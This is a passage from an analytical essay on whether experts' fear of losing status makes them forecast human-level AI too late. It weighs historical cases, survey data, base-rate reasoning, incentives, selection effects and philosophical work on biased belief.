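Threat could still have delayed his change of mind. In a 2007 interview he said progress was a little faster than he had expected, but he saw nothing resembling a human mind. In 2014 he was still "very skeptical" of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions of superhuman machines, though he worried that Kurzweil might be right. Perhaps he would have changed his mind ten years earlier if he had found the idea less horrible. He can't tell us, because he can't know which facts he would have noticed or remembered without the fear.

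Others at the 2014 meeting allow a crude comparison with Hofstadter. Several of the Google researchers expected human-level AI within 30 years and none of them seemed frightened, which fits the idea that fear goes with doubt. Mitchell doesn't fit it, because she was calmer than Hofstadter and at least as sceptical. She was surprised at how upset he was, and she had thought such machines were more than a century away.

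It is also unclear when Hofstadter changed his mind. A commenter in the online discussion *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* points out that he had expressed his fears in private for at least a decade, while his published articles were dismissive. He also continued to criticise AI in print. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his warning that it is "a deep mistake" to treat such systems as perfectly reliable authorities. He could believe this and still expect them to overtake people soon, but someone who had read only his published criticism could easily have thought he was much more sceptical than he was.

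### Flight and atomic energy

Experts have also dismissed machines that couldn't have rivalled them. In 1901 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote that an aircraft able to carry even one man wherever he liked would require a new metal or a new force. He repeated his doubts in October 1903, two months before the Wright brothers flew.

Newcomb had a mathematical argument against large flying machines. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a machine, its wings have four times the area but it weighs eight times as much, so each square metre of wing must carry twice the weight. But lift also increases with the square of speed. A machine twice the size can support itself by flying about 41% faster, and engines were becoming light and powerful enough to make this possible.

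Aeroplanes couldn't do an astronomer's work, so fear for his professional standing doesn't explain Newcomb's mistake. He may have been too proud of his argument to look for its flaws, but that kind of pride could affect any forecast.

Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in 1933 that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine", though he had a reason to hope that he was wrong. He was right about the method physicists then used, which was to split nuclei by firing particles at them. So few of the particles hit that the process used far more energy than it released. But in 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium nuclei could split in two, which made a self-sustaining chain reaction possible, and the first reactor ran in 1942.

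Atomic power would have made Rutherford's life's work even more important. If concern for his reputation had biased his forecast, it should have made him too optimistic.

### The forgotten cases

People remember experts' failed dismissals of new machines because the mistakes became funny or embarrassing, but they have little reason to repeat the sound ones. Few people can name a scientist who correctly said that some forgotten invention wouldn't work. A collection of famous mistakes can therefore make experts seem worse at judging new machines than they are.

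Suppose experts dismiss machines 1,000 times and are right 90% of the time. If people remember half of the 100 wrong dismissals but only 2% of the 900 right ones, they remember 50 wrong and 18 right. About 74% of the dismissals they remember are then wrong, although only 10% of all dismissals were.

To test whether status threat causes mistakes, we also need to know how often experts are wrong when nothing threatens their status, which requires four groups of cases. The table sorts the clearest cases by whether a machine was about to rival the expert at the skill he was known for.

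| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Standing at stake | Lee on his match with AlphaGo | Levy on his ten-year chess bet |
| Standing not at stake | Newcomb on flight, Rutherford on atomic energy, Lighthill on handwriting, McDermott on chess | Dreyfus on Simon's ten-year chess prediction, Lighthill on human-level AI in the 1980s |

Jefferson isn't in the table because his statement can't be scored. Hofstadter could go in the bottom left for his 1979 view of chess, since he was not known as a chess player. He is harder to place on music because people disagree about whether EMI's imitations were beautiful. He also wrote his prediction about music years before EMI threatened him.

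We can't calculate error rates from these few cases. We could easily add to the left-hand column, because people have collected famous mistakes for decades, but the right-hand column is much harder to fill, especially its top cell. We know about Levy because he made a public bet with a fixed date. A translator who correctly told her colleagues in 1965 that machines wouldn't replace them for thirty years probably left no record of it.

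The comparison would still work if sound dismissals were forgotten equally often in both rows. Suppose that experts in each row make 500 dismissals, of which 50 are wrong and 450 right, so threat makes no difference. With the same rates of remembering as before, each row would contain 25 wrong dismissals and nine right ones. Experts would seem to be wrong more often than they were, but by the same amount in both rows.

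People probably don't remember the two rows equally well, because a champion who promises to beat a machine and then loses to it makes a better story than a bystander who misjudged the same match. If people remember 80% of threatened experts' wrong dismissals instead of 50%, the top row would have 40 wrong cases and nine right ones, while the bottom row would still have 25 wrong and nine right. Threatened experts would then seem to be wrong more often even though they weren't.

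The wording of a dismissal also affects whether it can be proved right. "Not within ten years" can be confirmed once ten years have passed, but "never" can only be proved wrong or remain unresolved. If threatened experts say "never" more often, their predictions will add entries to the left-hand column over time but none to the right-hand column.

A historian could avoid much of this by choosing the sources before looking at the outcomes. She might take every prediction with a date in the proceedings of major computing conferences between 1950 and 2000, including the optimistic ones. One group of readers, who didn't know the outcomes, would rate how much each speaker had to lose, and another group would score the predictions for accuracy. She would still have to compare speakers who knew the same things about the machines.

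## Explanations that need no threat

Newcomb was wrong about aeroplanes, and superforecasters were wrong about language models, although neither had a reputation that the machines could damage. Forecasters can therefore place AI advances too far in the future for reasons unrelated to pride. They may be relying on AI's long record of missed predictions, or they may find exponential growth hard to imagine. Their profession may punish some errors more than others. The people who become experts and answer surveys may also have had unusual views from the start.

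### Sixty years of broken promises

The founders of AI gave some very early dates. In a 1957 talk, published with Allen Newell the next year, Herbert Simon said that in a "visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traces this and many other predictions to their original sources. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would start rapidly improving themselves in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent" machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

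Funders lost patience. In 1966 an advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and none was about to, and the US government cancelled all its funding for machine translation. Funding for neural network research almost disappeared after Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple versions of the networks had severe limits. After the Lighthill report of 1973, the British government ended its support for AI research in all but two universities. A second boom began around 1980 with expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow problem. By 1986 one of them was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year, but this boom also collapsed.

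Muehlhauser's impression is that researchers learned from this. After about 1973, few of them discussed human-level machines as something to expect in the next few decades. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said it would take more than 50 years and another 50 said never (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

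The early promises were less extreme than people now remember. Simon's best-known prediction, from 1960, is that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% already expected human-level machines to take more than 50 years. Researchers who believe that experts have promised such machines every decade since the 1950s are using an exaggerated base rate, which would make their forecasts too late even if pride played no part.

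### The rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to turn a record of failure into a forecast. His rule of succession assumes that each year has the same chance of success, and that every possible value of this chance, from 0 to 1, is equally likely at the start. After *n* years without success, the chance that the next year also fails is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). The chance that all of the next *m* years fail is

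(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. This equals one half when *m* = *n* + 1, so the median wait is *n* + 1 years.

An impartial forecaster who knew only how long AI research had gone without producing human-level AI could put the median remaining wait at one year more than the time already passed. People usually date the field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so in 2016 this rule gave a wait of 61 years, until 2077. In 2023 it gave 68 years, until 2091. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. Those dates are 16 and 44 years earlier than the rule's, so we don't need status threat to explain why the researchers didn't give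 earlier dates.

An impartial person using the rule could have given such dates, but researchers may have reached them another way. Their date for full automation of labour, 2116, was 25 years later than the rule's date for 2023, so base rates alone don't explain it.

Laplace's rule is generous to AI. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research, which nobody should have believed in 1956. If the first year's chance is instead 1 in *X*, with all else unchanged, the median wait after *n* years without success becomes *n* + *X* − 1 years. Davidson looked at other ambitious technologies that scientists had seriously tried to build, and thought 1 in 300 was a reasonable starting point. The median wait from 2023 is then 67 + 299 = 366 years, or until 2389. After allowing for growth in research effort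 and computing power, he put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

Past failure to build AGI can justify only limited doubt that it will arrive. Davidson found that anyone who gave AGI less than about a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 must have believed, before AI research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. A researcher who says "never" therefore needs a further reason, which might be a good technical argument or might be pride.

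The researchers' date also moved 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023, while the rule's date moved 14 years later. Each year without success moves the rule's date two years later, because the expected wait starts one year later and is one year longer. Whatever the researchers thought of the field's record, they were clearly also responding to what machines had learned to do.

An experiment could separate this explanation from status threat. A survey could show a random half of its respondents a list of failed predictions about AI before asking for forecasts. If base rates matter, the list should lead people who hadn't known the history to give later dates, for surgery as much as for their own job. A self-affirmation exercise should make no difference.

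### Whether past failure is the right guide

The usual objection to this use of base rates is that it ignores AI's steady, measurable progress. Laplace's rule treats every year without human-level AI as the same kind of failure, however much machines improved that year. In 2026, the year the Riemann hypothesis was proved, the rule gives a median date of 2097 for human-level AI, six years later than it gave in 2023. Measures of progress would be a better guide than the number of years that have passed.

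The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) points to one such sign, the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete, measured by how long they take a person. That length has been doubling every five to seven months. At that rate, AI would take two and a half to three and a half years to go from three-hour tasks to 192-hour tasks, or more than a month of full-time work. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that this growth was about to level off. On the day their paper appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the trend.

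A trend can show how fast AI is improving, but not how much more it must improve to reach human level. Nobody knows what length of task a machine must be able to complete before it can do everything. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish progress through "grind", which needs only money and hard work, from progress through "insight", which needs a new idea. Forecasters can use trends to predict grind well. Someone who thinks that human-level AI requires several new ideas can accept all the trend data and still expect a long wait.

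Their example of something that requires insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Laplace's rule, applied in 2012 after 153 years without a proof, would have given a median date of 2166 and about an 8% chance of a proof by 2026 (1 − 154/168). The proof came in 2026, but this doesn't refute the rule, because events with an 8% chance happen quite often. But a forecaster who had watched AI improve at mathematics could have given a much better estimate by 2025 than one who had only counted the years.

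Forecasters who accept the rule still have to decide what to count. If they count research effort, and total effort doubles every ten years, the median wait is about ten years, because the next ten years will contain as much effort as all of history. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* makes a similar argument about the growing number of people in a position to make the forecast. With a 1-in-300 chance in the first year, Davidson's estimate for 2036 is 4% if he counts calendar years, 8% if he counts researcher-years and 15% if he counts computing power. Another commenter, on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, thinks the whole approach is useless because AI research never had a clear "first trial" with a sensible probability.

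Sensible people can therefore use the same history to defend dates from the 2030s to the 2300s. This makes base rates a weaker alternative to status threat as an explanation for late forecasts, since Kunda's work suggests that what people want can influence which rules of inference they use. An expert who wants a late date could count calendar years and never think of counting computing power, and an enthusiast could do the reverse. The objection from measured progress also matters more for recent forecasts. Researchers in 2016 had no graph of task lengths to consult, so base rates were a better reason to forecast a late date then than they are now.

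### Exponential growth bias

People tend to underestimate exponential growth, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. Meikle explains it in his dissertation with the example of a disease that infects one person on the first day and then spreads so that the number of infected people doubles every day. After 27 days it has reached less than 1% of the world's population and most people would feel fairly safe, but a week later everyone has it. Psychologists have found the bias in forecasts of pollution and retirement savings, and it persists when people can see the numbers in a table or on a graph.

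The same mistake could lead people to predict AI capabilities too late. Suppose a system could complete 45-minute tasks a year ago and can complete three-hour tasks now. Someone who expects the same amount of progress each year will add two and a quarter hours to the task length every year, while someone who expects the same percentage growth will multiply it by four.

| Task length | Adding 2.25 hours a year | Doubling every six months |
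|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4 years | 1 year |
| 192 hours | 84 years | 3 years |

Meikle gives a real case. In 1990 biologists set out to read the human genome in 15 years, although they had read only one ten-thousandth of it in the previous year. At that rate it would have taken about 10,000 years. If their annual output doubled every year, they would finish in the fourteenth year, since 2¹⁴ is about 16,000, and the work actually took 13 years.

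This bias should affect everyone, including people with no status at stake. Showing people a correctly calculated table should lead them to forecast earlier dates, while reassuring them about their worth should have no effect. The scored forecasts fit this fairly well, since superforecasters and the public underestimated AI and the experts did somewhat better. Meikle and Bonner's participants also underestimated AI, though they may have disliked the conclusion as well as miscalculated it.

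AI researchers ought to be less prone to this error than most people because they work with exponential curves all the time. They may also have good reason not to extend the curves. A dollar bought one transistor in 1968 and 10 million in 2002, but machines did not become 10 million times as intelligent. Nobody knows how much ability the next doubling of computing power will add.

The bias also doesn't explain why researchers put their own job last. As the table shows, it stretches long waits much more than short ones, so it could turn a small gap between surgery and AI research into a gap of decades. But researchers must already have some other reason to think AI research is harder for machines than surgery.

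### The price of a wrong forecast

In 1976 McDermott wrote that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". In a field with that reputation, a researcher who predicts human-level machines too early embarrasses himself and his colleagues. If the machines arrive sooner than he predicted, many others will have made the same mistake, and everyone will be too busy to check his forecast.

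A researcher who cares about these penalties will report a later date than he believes. Suppose his penalty is *a* for each year his forecast is too early and *b* for each year it is too late. Moving his date one year later reduces his penalty by *a* if the machines have not yet arrived by then and increases it by *b* if they have. He should therefore keep moving it until the chance of arrival by that date is *a* / (*a* + *b*). If early errors are penalized three times as heavily as late ones, he will report the date by which he is 75% sure the machines will exist.

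Forecasts can shift a lot when early and late errors have unequal consequences. If a forecaster thinks the chance of arrival is the same each year until it happens, and is 50% within 20 years, then it is 75% within 40 years. Reporting the date by which he is 75% sure, instead of 50%, doubles his public forecast. For the head of a company that needs investors, a forecast that is too late may do three times as much harm as one that is too early. With the same beliefs, she would report the date by which she is 25% sure, which is only about eight years away. Both could be doing this knowingly, whereas people usually don't notice their own motivated reasoning.

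If researchers give late dates mainly because they fear looking foolish, rather than because of status threat, they should give earlier dates in private than in public, and earlier dates when they are paid for accuracy. Nobody seems to have compared the same researchers' public and private forecasts. Grace and colleagues promised anonymity, which should have reduced the fear, but researchers who have publicly given late dates for years may now believe them.

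Simple conformity is a less likely explanation, because many researchers apparently didn't know what their colleagues expected, which would make it hard to match their views. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", although the dates researchers gave varied enormously.

Incentives can also favour dates that are neither very early nor very late. Armstrong and Sotala discuss the old joke that AI is always about 20 years away. Such a prediction lets a researcher claim to work on something important and probably retire before anyone can prove him wrong. Of the 95 dated predictions they examined, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of 55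 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

Observers have also questioned the motives of people who warn about AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints that AI Impacts, which ran Grace and colleagues' surveys, has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments *against* expecting extinction, and that her colleagues' views vary. The complaints are mainly about the extinction questions and give no reason to think anyone altered the forecast dates.

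Incentives can't explain all the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Their employers reward them in much the same way. The report still recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose futures they predict, which seems wise even if most forecasters are honest.

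### Who becomes an expert

People who expect a field to succeed are more likely to join it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that AI experts' predicted dates for human-level AI are therefore probably too early. If 100 equally well-informed students each expected human-level AI in a different year from 2030 to 2129, their median date would be about 2080. If the 40 most optimistic became AI researchers, the median researcher would say about 2050, although nobody had changed their mind.

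The bias should be stronger among people who specialise in building AGI, and their forecasts do differ as expected. In AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the median date among public predictions made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. But there were only 41 predictions, including six from the last group.

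These figures matter partly because an influential earlier comparison was wrong. Armstrong and Sotala reported that 62 predictions by experts looked almost the same as 33 by non-experts, and concluded that experts added nothing. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than a model or an argument, but they took it to record whether the person making the prediction was an expert, so the inventor Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them. Half of those from people outside AI and futurism were more than 75 years away, compared with 23% of those from AI researchers and 8% from AGI researchers.

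If status threat were the main reason for late dates, AI researchers should give later dates than outsiders, but in the corrected data they give earlier ones. Walsh found the opposite when he compared experts with readers of *The Conversation*, who expected machines sooner, so the answer seems to depend on which outsiders one asks. Both groups of outsiders are unusual, since the first had published predictions about AI and the second had read an article about poker-playing computers to the end.

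In a more recent comparison, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the public when AI would have subjective experiences. Both groups gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance. Experts who felt threatened might be expected to insist that machines will never feel anything, even if they accepted that machines will do their work. The AI researchers did not give this answer more often than the public did, though one version of the question didn't let anyone answer "never".

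Selection might not explain the gaps between groups either. AGI researchers may give early dates because they know more, or because they underestimate how long their own projects will take. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* tried to work out what pattern of dates each cause would produce, and found that the patterns would all look much alike.

### Who joins a laboratory and who answers

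Selection continues after people enter the field. Someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away has little reason to join a company that is trying to build it this decade. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares surveys of staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to surveys of specialists in the philosophy of religion, most of whom believe in God even though most philosophers don't. Such selection could produce the gap between laboratory staff and academics without anyone feeling threatened or flattered.

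If selection is the whole explanation, people who join a laboratory should already have forecast early dates as doctoral students, and their forecasts shouldn't change much after they join.

Then some people answer surveys and others don't. Müller and Bostrom invited four groups in 2012 and 2013:

| Group | Responses | Response rate | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
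| Participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 |

People from the AGI conferences made up about 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered, and their median forecast of 2040 matched the median for the whole survey. The most cited authors had the greatest reputations to protect, but their median was the same as that of the Greek researchers and only two years later than that of the philosophy conference, whose participants often doubted large claims about AI. This is weak evidence because there were so few answers, but it doesn't suggest that fame makes people much more sceptical.

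Sceptics may also refuse to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he had declined Grace and colleagues' survey because many of its questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He also objected to questions that asked respondents to assume HLMI would eventually exist. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people with less email.

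If sceptics stay away from the surveys, the published dates are earlier than the field's real opinion. Selection into the field, the laboratories and the surveys would then all push dates earlier, so selection can't explain why the forecasts were too late. But it could hide a delay caused by status threat. If most of the field are optimists and pride makes them give dates a few years later than they otherwise would, those dates may look ordinary.

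### The explanations compared

Four observations help to distinguish these explanations. Researchers expect machines to take over their own job later than the other jobs in the survey. Seniority and citations have no clear effect on when researchers expect HLMI, though the tests could have missed a moderate one. Researchers also underestimated AI outside their own field, most obviously in mathematics. Academics are more sceptical than laboratory staff that AI research will be automated rapidly.

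Only status threat and familiarity directly explain why researchers expect machines to master their own job last. Familiarity is the idea that people see the difficulties of work they know well. It doesn't easily explain the forecasts for mathematics, because people who don't know a job's difficulties should expect machines to master it too early, and the researchers' dates were about two decades too late. Status threat doesn't easily explain those forecasts either, since few AI researchers are known for proving theorems. Base rates and exponential growth bias easily explain the error but do little to explain why laboratory staff and academics disagree.

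In the table, "misfit" is evidence only against an explanation being the main cause, because several causes can act at once. The mathematics entry for incentives assumes that researchers who are cautious in public stay cautious in anonymous surveys.

| Explanation | Own job last | No clear seniority effect | Underestimates outside own field | Academics more sceptical than laboratory staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
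| Status threat | Fit | Misfit | Misfit | Fit |
| Familiarity | Fit | Silent | Misfit | Silent |
| Base rates | Silent | Fit | Fit | Silent |
| Exponential growth bias | Silent | Fit | Fit | Silent |
| Incentives | Silent | Silent | Fit | Fit |
| Selection | Silent | Silent | Misfit | Fit |

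## What a proven bias would mean for using the forecasts

Even if an experiment proved that status threat makes experts forecast later dates, those forecasts could still be right. Ignoring sceptical experts altogether, as many people would be tempted to do, would be an example of the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of treating the cause of a belief as proof that it is false. For example, a boy who believes that whales are mammals only because he saw it in a cartoon is still right.

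The writer C. S. Lewis complained in 1941 that people no longer refuted their opponents, but assumed they were wrong and explained how they had become so silly. He called this "Bulverism", after an imaginary man, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver decided that he would never need to refute anybody, but his father was right about triangles, whatever his motives for saying so.

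Lewis gave the example of someone who does his accounts and concludes that he has a lot of money in the bank. This may be wishful thinking, but the only way to find out is to check the sums. His wishes matter only if the sums are wrong, in which case they may help to explain the mistake. By this standard, when an AI researcher argues that machines lack some important ability, the reply should address whether they lack it.

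### When we can't check the sums

Lewis's advice is harder to follow when someone else has done the accounts and we can't see the books. Learning that the accountant was drunk gives us a reason to rely less on his figure, but no evidence that the true balance is lower. Most people who use AI forecasts are in this position, because survey respondents give dates without arguments. Checking an expert's stated reasons only partly solves the problem, because those reasons may all be good and we still won't see the ones that a motivated expert failed to think of.

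Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant influences, which affect a belief but have no bearing on whether it is true. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) starts with G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that people who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain philosophical distinction and people who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. He thought the two universities were equally good, so he had reason to worry that he believed in the distinction only because of where he had studied. AI researchers have a similar problem. In the 2016 survey, those who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America gave dates for high-level machine intelligence that were 44 years apart.

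The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that a person with good reasons for a belief could ignore the discovery that his upbringing had led him to it, and consider himself lucky to have had the right upbringing. Vavova disagrees. If you learned that someone had hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should become less sure of it, even though the hypnosis is not evidence about Maine's capital.

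She also imagines an experiment in which you watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then email you to say that half of the participants saw hidden images that primed them to find the data convincing, but they won't tell you which half you were in. You can't reasonably reply that pet therapy works and you believe it does, so you were in the half that wasn't primed, because that argument relies on the very belief in question.

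Vavova argues that you should revise a belief as far as you can if you have a good reason to think you are mistaken, and that reason doesn't depend on the belief itself or the arguments for it. The mere possibility of bias doesn't count as such a reason, or we would have to doubt everything. A 70% chance that you were primed should worry you more than a 30% chance. She adds that you usually can't correct for an influence unless you know how it affected you, so you can sometimes know that something is wrong without knowing which way to revise your belief.

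Evidence of this kind is called *higher-order evidence*, because it is about how well someone has handled the other evidence. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne 2015) uses the example of a pilot above 10,000 feet who has worked out how much fuel she has left. Lack of oxygen at that height can ruin people's reasoning while they feel clear-headed, so she should trust her answer less. Doing the calculation again won't help much, and she needs something like an oxygen detector instead.

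An expert who learns that status threat biases many people in his position can't rule out the bias in himself by rereading his own arguments. Arguing against his own view might help, but Ballantyne cites psychologists who found that the harder people try this, the more convinced they often become that they were right.

### Accusing a particular expert

Even if experts as a group were shown to be biased, we wouldn't know which individual experts were. Ballantyne describes a man at a school music contest who says that Aksel played better than Kirsten. You then learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without judging the performances yourself. But if he is also a professional judge with special training in avoiding favouritism, it is much less clear that you should.

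Discounting someone's opinion as biased is justified only if you have good reason to think that the suspected factor biases this type of judgment and applies to this person, and have looked properly for anything that might counteract it. The case against a sceptical AI researcher is usually weak by this standard. Nobody has run the experiment that would show whether status threat moves forecasts, many researchers gain status from advances in AI, and some have had their earlier forecasts scored, which gives them a reason to be careful.

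Disagreeing with an expert is not enough reason to dismiss the expert as biased. Ballantyne points out that anyone could use this method to dismiss every opponent, including people who know far more. People also tend to see bias in those they disagree with. In one study, American and Canadian students who opposed the US president's decision to invade Iraq saw self-interest as a bigger influence on him than students who supported the decision did. People judge others' bias by their behaviour but look for their own by examining their thoughts, where they rarely find any. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot. Someone who accuses sceptics of protecting their pride should therefore ask what he would lose if they were right.

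### A worked correction

In the earlier model of unequal weights, an expert reported a 20% chance when full weight on the evidence would have given 50%. Suppose a reader hears 20% from a forecaster and is 30% sure that this distortion is present. The reader's own estimate should then be

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50% = 29%

This assumes that the reader has no other evidence and would adopt the forecaster's number if there were no distortion. It also assumes that the distortion is either absent or exactly this large, and that the reader puts the chance of distortion at 30% after hearing the forecast. If the reader instead put it at 30% beforehand, and distorted experts are twice as likely as others to say 20%, the chance of distortion rises to 46% and the corrected forecast to 34%.

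A difference of nine percentage points can matter a lot. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, the 20% forecast puts the median date 31 years away and the 50% forecast puts it ten years away. A reader who gives these forecasts weights of 70% and 30% should then put the median date about 22 years away.

The correction is much smaller if the reader doesn't know the size or direction of the bias. In the table, the chance of distortion is always 30%, and where several distortions are possible, they are equally likely. Raising a forecast from 6% to 20% changes the odds by the same factor as lowering one from 50% to 20%.

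| What the evidence supports if the 20% is distorted | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 29% |
| 50% or 25% | 25% |
| 50% or 6% | 22% |
| 50%, 25%, 16% or 6% | 21% |

Uncertainty about the size of the distortion reduces the correction here only because the other possibility is a smaller distortion. If the reader thought the undistorted forecast could be 30% or 70%, the average would still be 50% and the correction would still be nine points. Uncertainty about the direction of the distortion reduces the correction more, because the possible errors partly cancel.

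A reader with their own evidence should usually move less. If their own estimate is 40% and they give the expert's number equal weight, their combined estimate rises from 30% to about 35%.

### Enthusiasts, company leaders and people who warn of catastrophe

The same calculation applies to people with the opposite motive. If the head of an AI company reports a 50% chance, and an undistorted reading of the evidence would give 20%, a reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that the report is distorted should estimate 41%. A reader who adjusts the sceptic's forecast by nine points but leaves the company leader's unchanged needs a reason for treating them differently.

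Kumar and colleagues suspect both company leaders and AI's critics of motivated reasoning, but they insist that this suspicion doesn't refute the critics' arguments, and they spend most of their essay on the arguments themselves. They point out that intellectuals who criticise AI are experts on the institutions it may be damaging, so their position could help them see the damage clearly. A company leader's position gives her a reason to exaggerate, but it may also have let her see models that the public hasn't.

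Even the direction of the bias is hard to predict for people who warn of catastrophe. Their reputations may improve if dangerous machines arrive soon, but anyone who fears such machines also has a reason to hope they are far away. Unless a reader has evidence that one of these motives is stronger, the correction to their forecast dates should be close to zero.

The direction of the bias was also the main issue in an online forum discussion about why the superforecasters in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research gave lower estimates of AI risk than specialists did. One participant suggested that AI safety researchers had an incentive to exaggerate, since their jobs and status depended on the risk being high. Another replied that the opposite story was just as easy to tell, since AI developers benefit from playing the risk down. The same argument would work for nuclear war or climate change.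 The critic accepted that motivated reasoning exists and might explain part of the gap, but wanted further evidence. Others doubted that the incentive existed, since safety work is a poor way to become rich and famous and safety researchers could easily find other jobs.

This is a good objection to motives invented after someone has given an opinion. If we could find a motive to fit any forecast, the motive gives us no reason to adjust it. The objection is weaker against a prediction made in advance. The claim that researchers give later dates for the automation of their own jobs when someone threatens their standing could turn out to be false, and nobody could then defend it by proposing the opposite motive.

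### Motive or track record?

A reader can also correct forecasts by checking how the forecaster's earlier ones turned out. If she gave a 20% chance to each of 100 unrelated events and 35 of them happened, her next 20% probably means about 35%. The reader can make this correction without knowing whether pride, caution or bad arithmetic caused the error.

Track records also measure the combined effect of all the forecaster's biases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that optimistic people tend to become AI researchers, which makes the field's average date five years too early, while status threat makes it four years later. The published date would be one year too early, and a reader who corrected for status threat alone would make it five years too early. Correcting for a proven bias can therefore make a forecast less accurate if other biases push in the opposite direction.

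For forecasts about the next year or two, where many similar questions have already resolved, the track record is usually the better guide. A few resolved forecasts aren't enough to judge a forecaster. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives five unrelated events a 20% chance each, at least three of them will happen about 6% of the time. Forecasts about AI are also usually related to each other, so a few of them are even weaker evidence.

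Evidence about motive is more useful when a forecaster has no relevant track record, as with questions that will take decades to resolve, or when the forecaster's interests have changed. The forecasts a researcher made at a university may be a poor guide to how she will forecast after joining an AI company, and a mathematician who was well calibrated about chess programs may be less so about programs that prove theorems. A reader who uses both track records and evidence about motive has to avoid counting the same bias twice, because the record already includes any effect of motive on the earlier forecasts.

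Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, discusses the view that within a few years AI will automate AI research, far surpass humans and transform the world soon afterwards. He says it would be wrong to dismiss this as the ramblings of charlatans, partly because some people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously. Their records are a good reason to listen. But someone who correctly predicted test scores and company revenues hasn't shown that they can predict how quickly superhuman machines would change an economy, since nobody has ever scored a forecast of that.

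Ballantyne suggests recusal, in which a journal editor or a dean with a personal interest leaves a decision to others. Recusal in AI forecasting would exclude much of the relevant expertise, because the people with the least at stake also tend to know the least. In the scored forecasts, the public and the superforecasters made larger errors than the experts. It may be better to keep the interested experts and ask people with opposing interests to forecast the same questions.

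### Scepticism about effects

Even a large correction for status threat would leave some sceptical views unchanged, because they aren't about what machines can do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but doubt that society will change as fast, because people and organisations have to change first. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found a safe way to shorten them.

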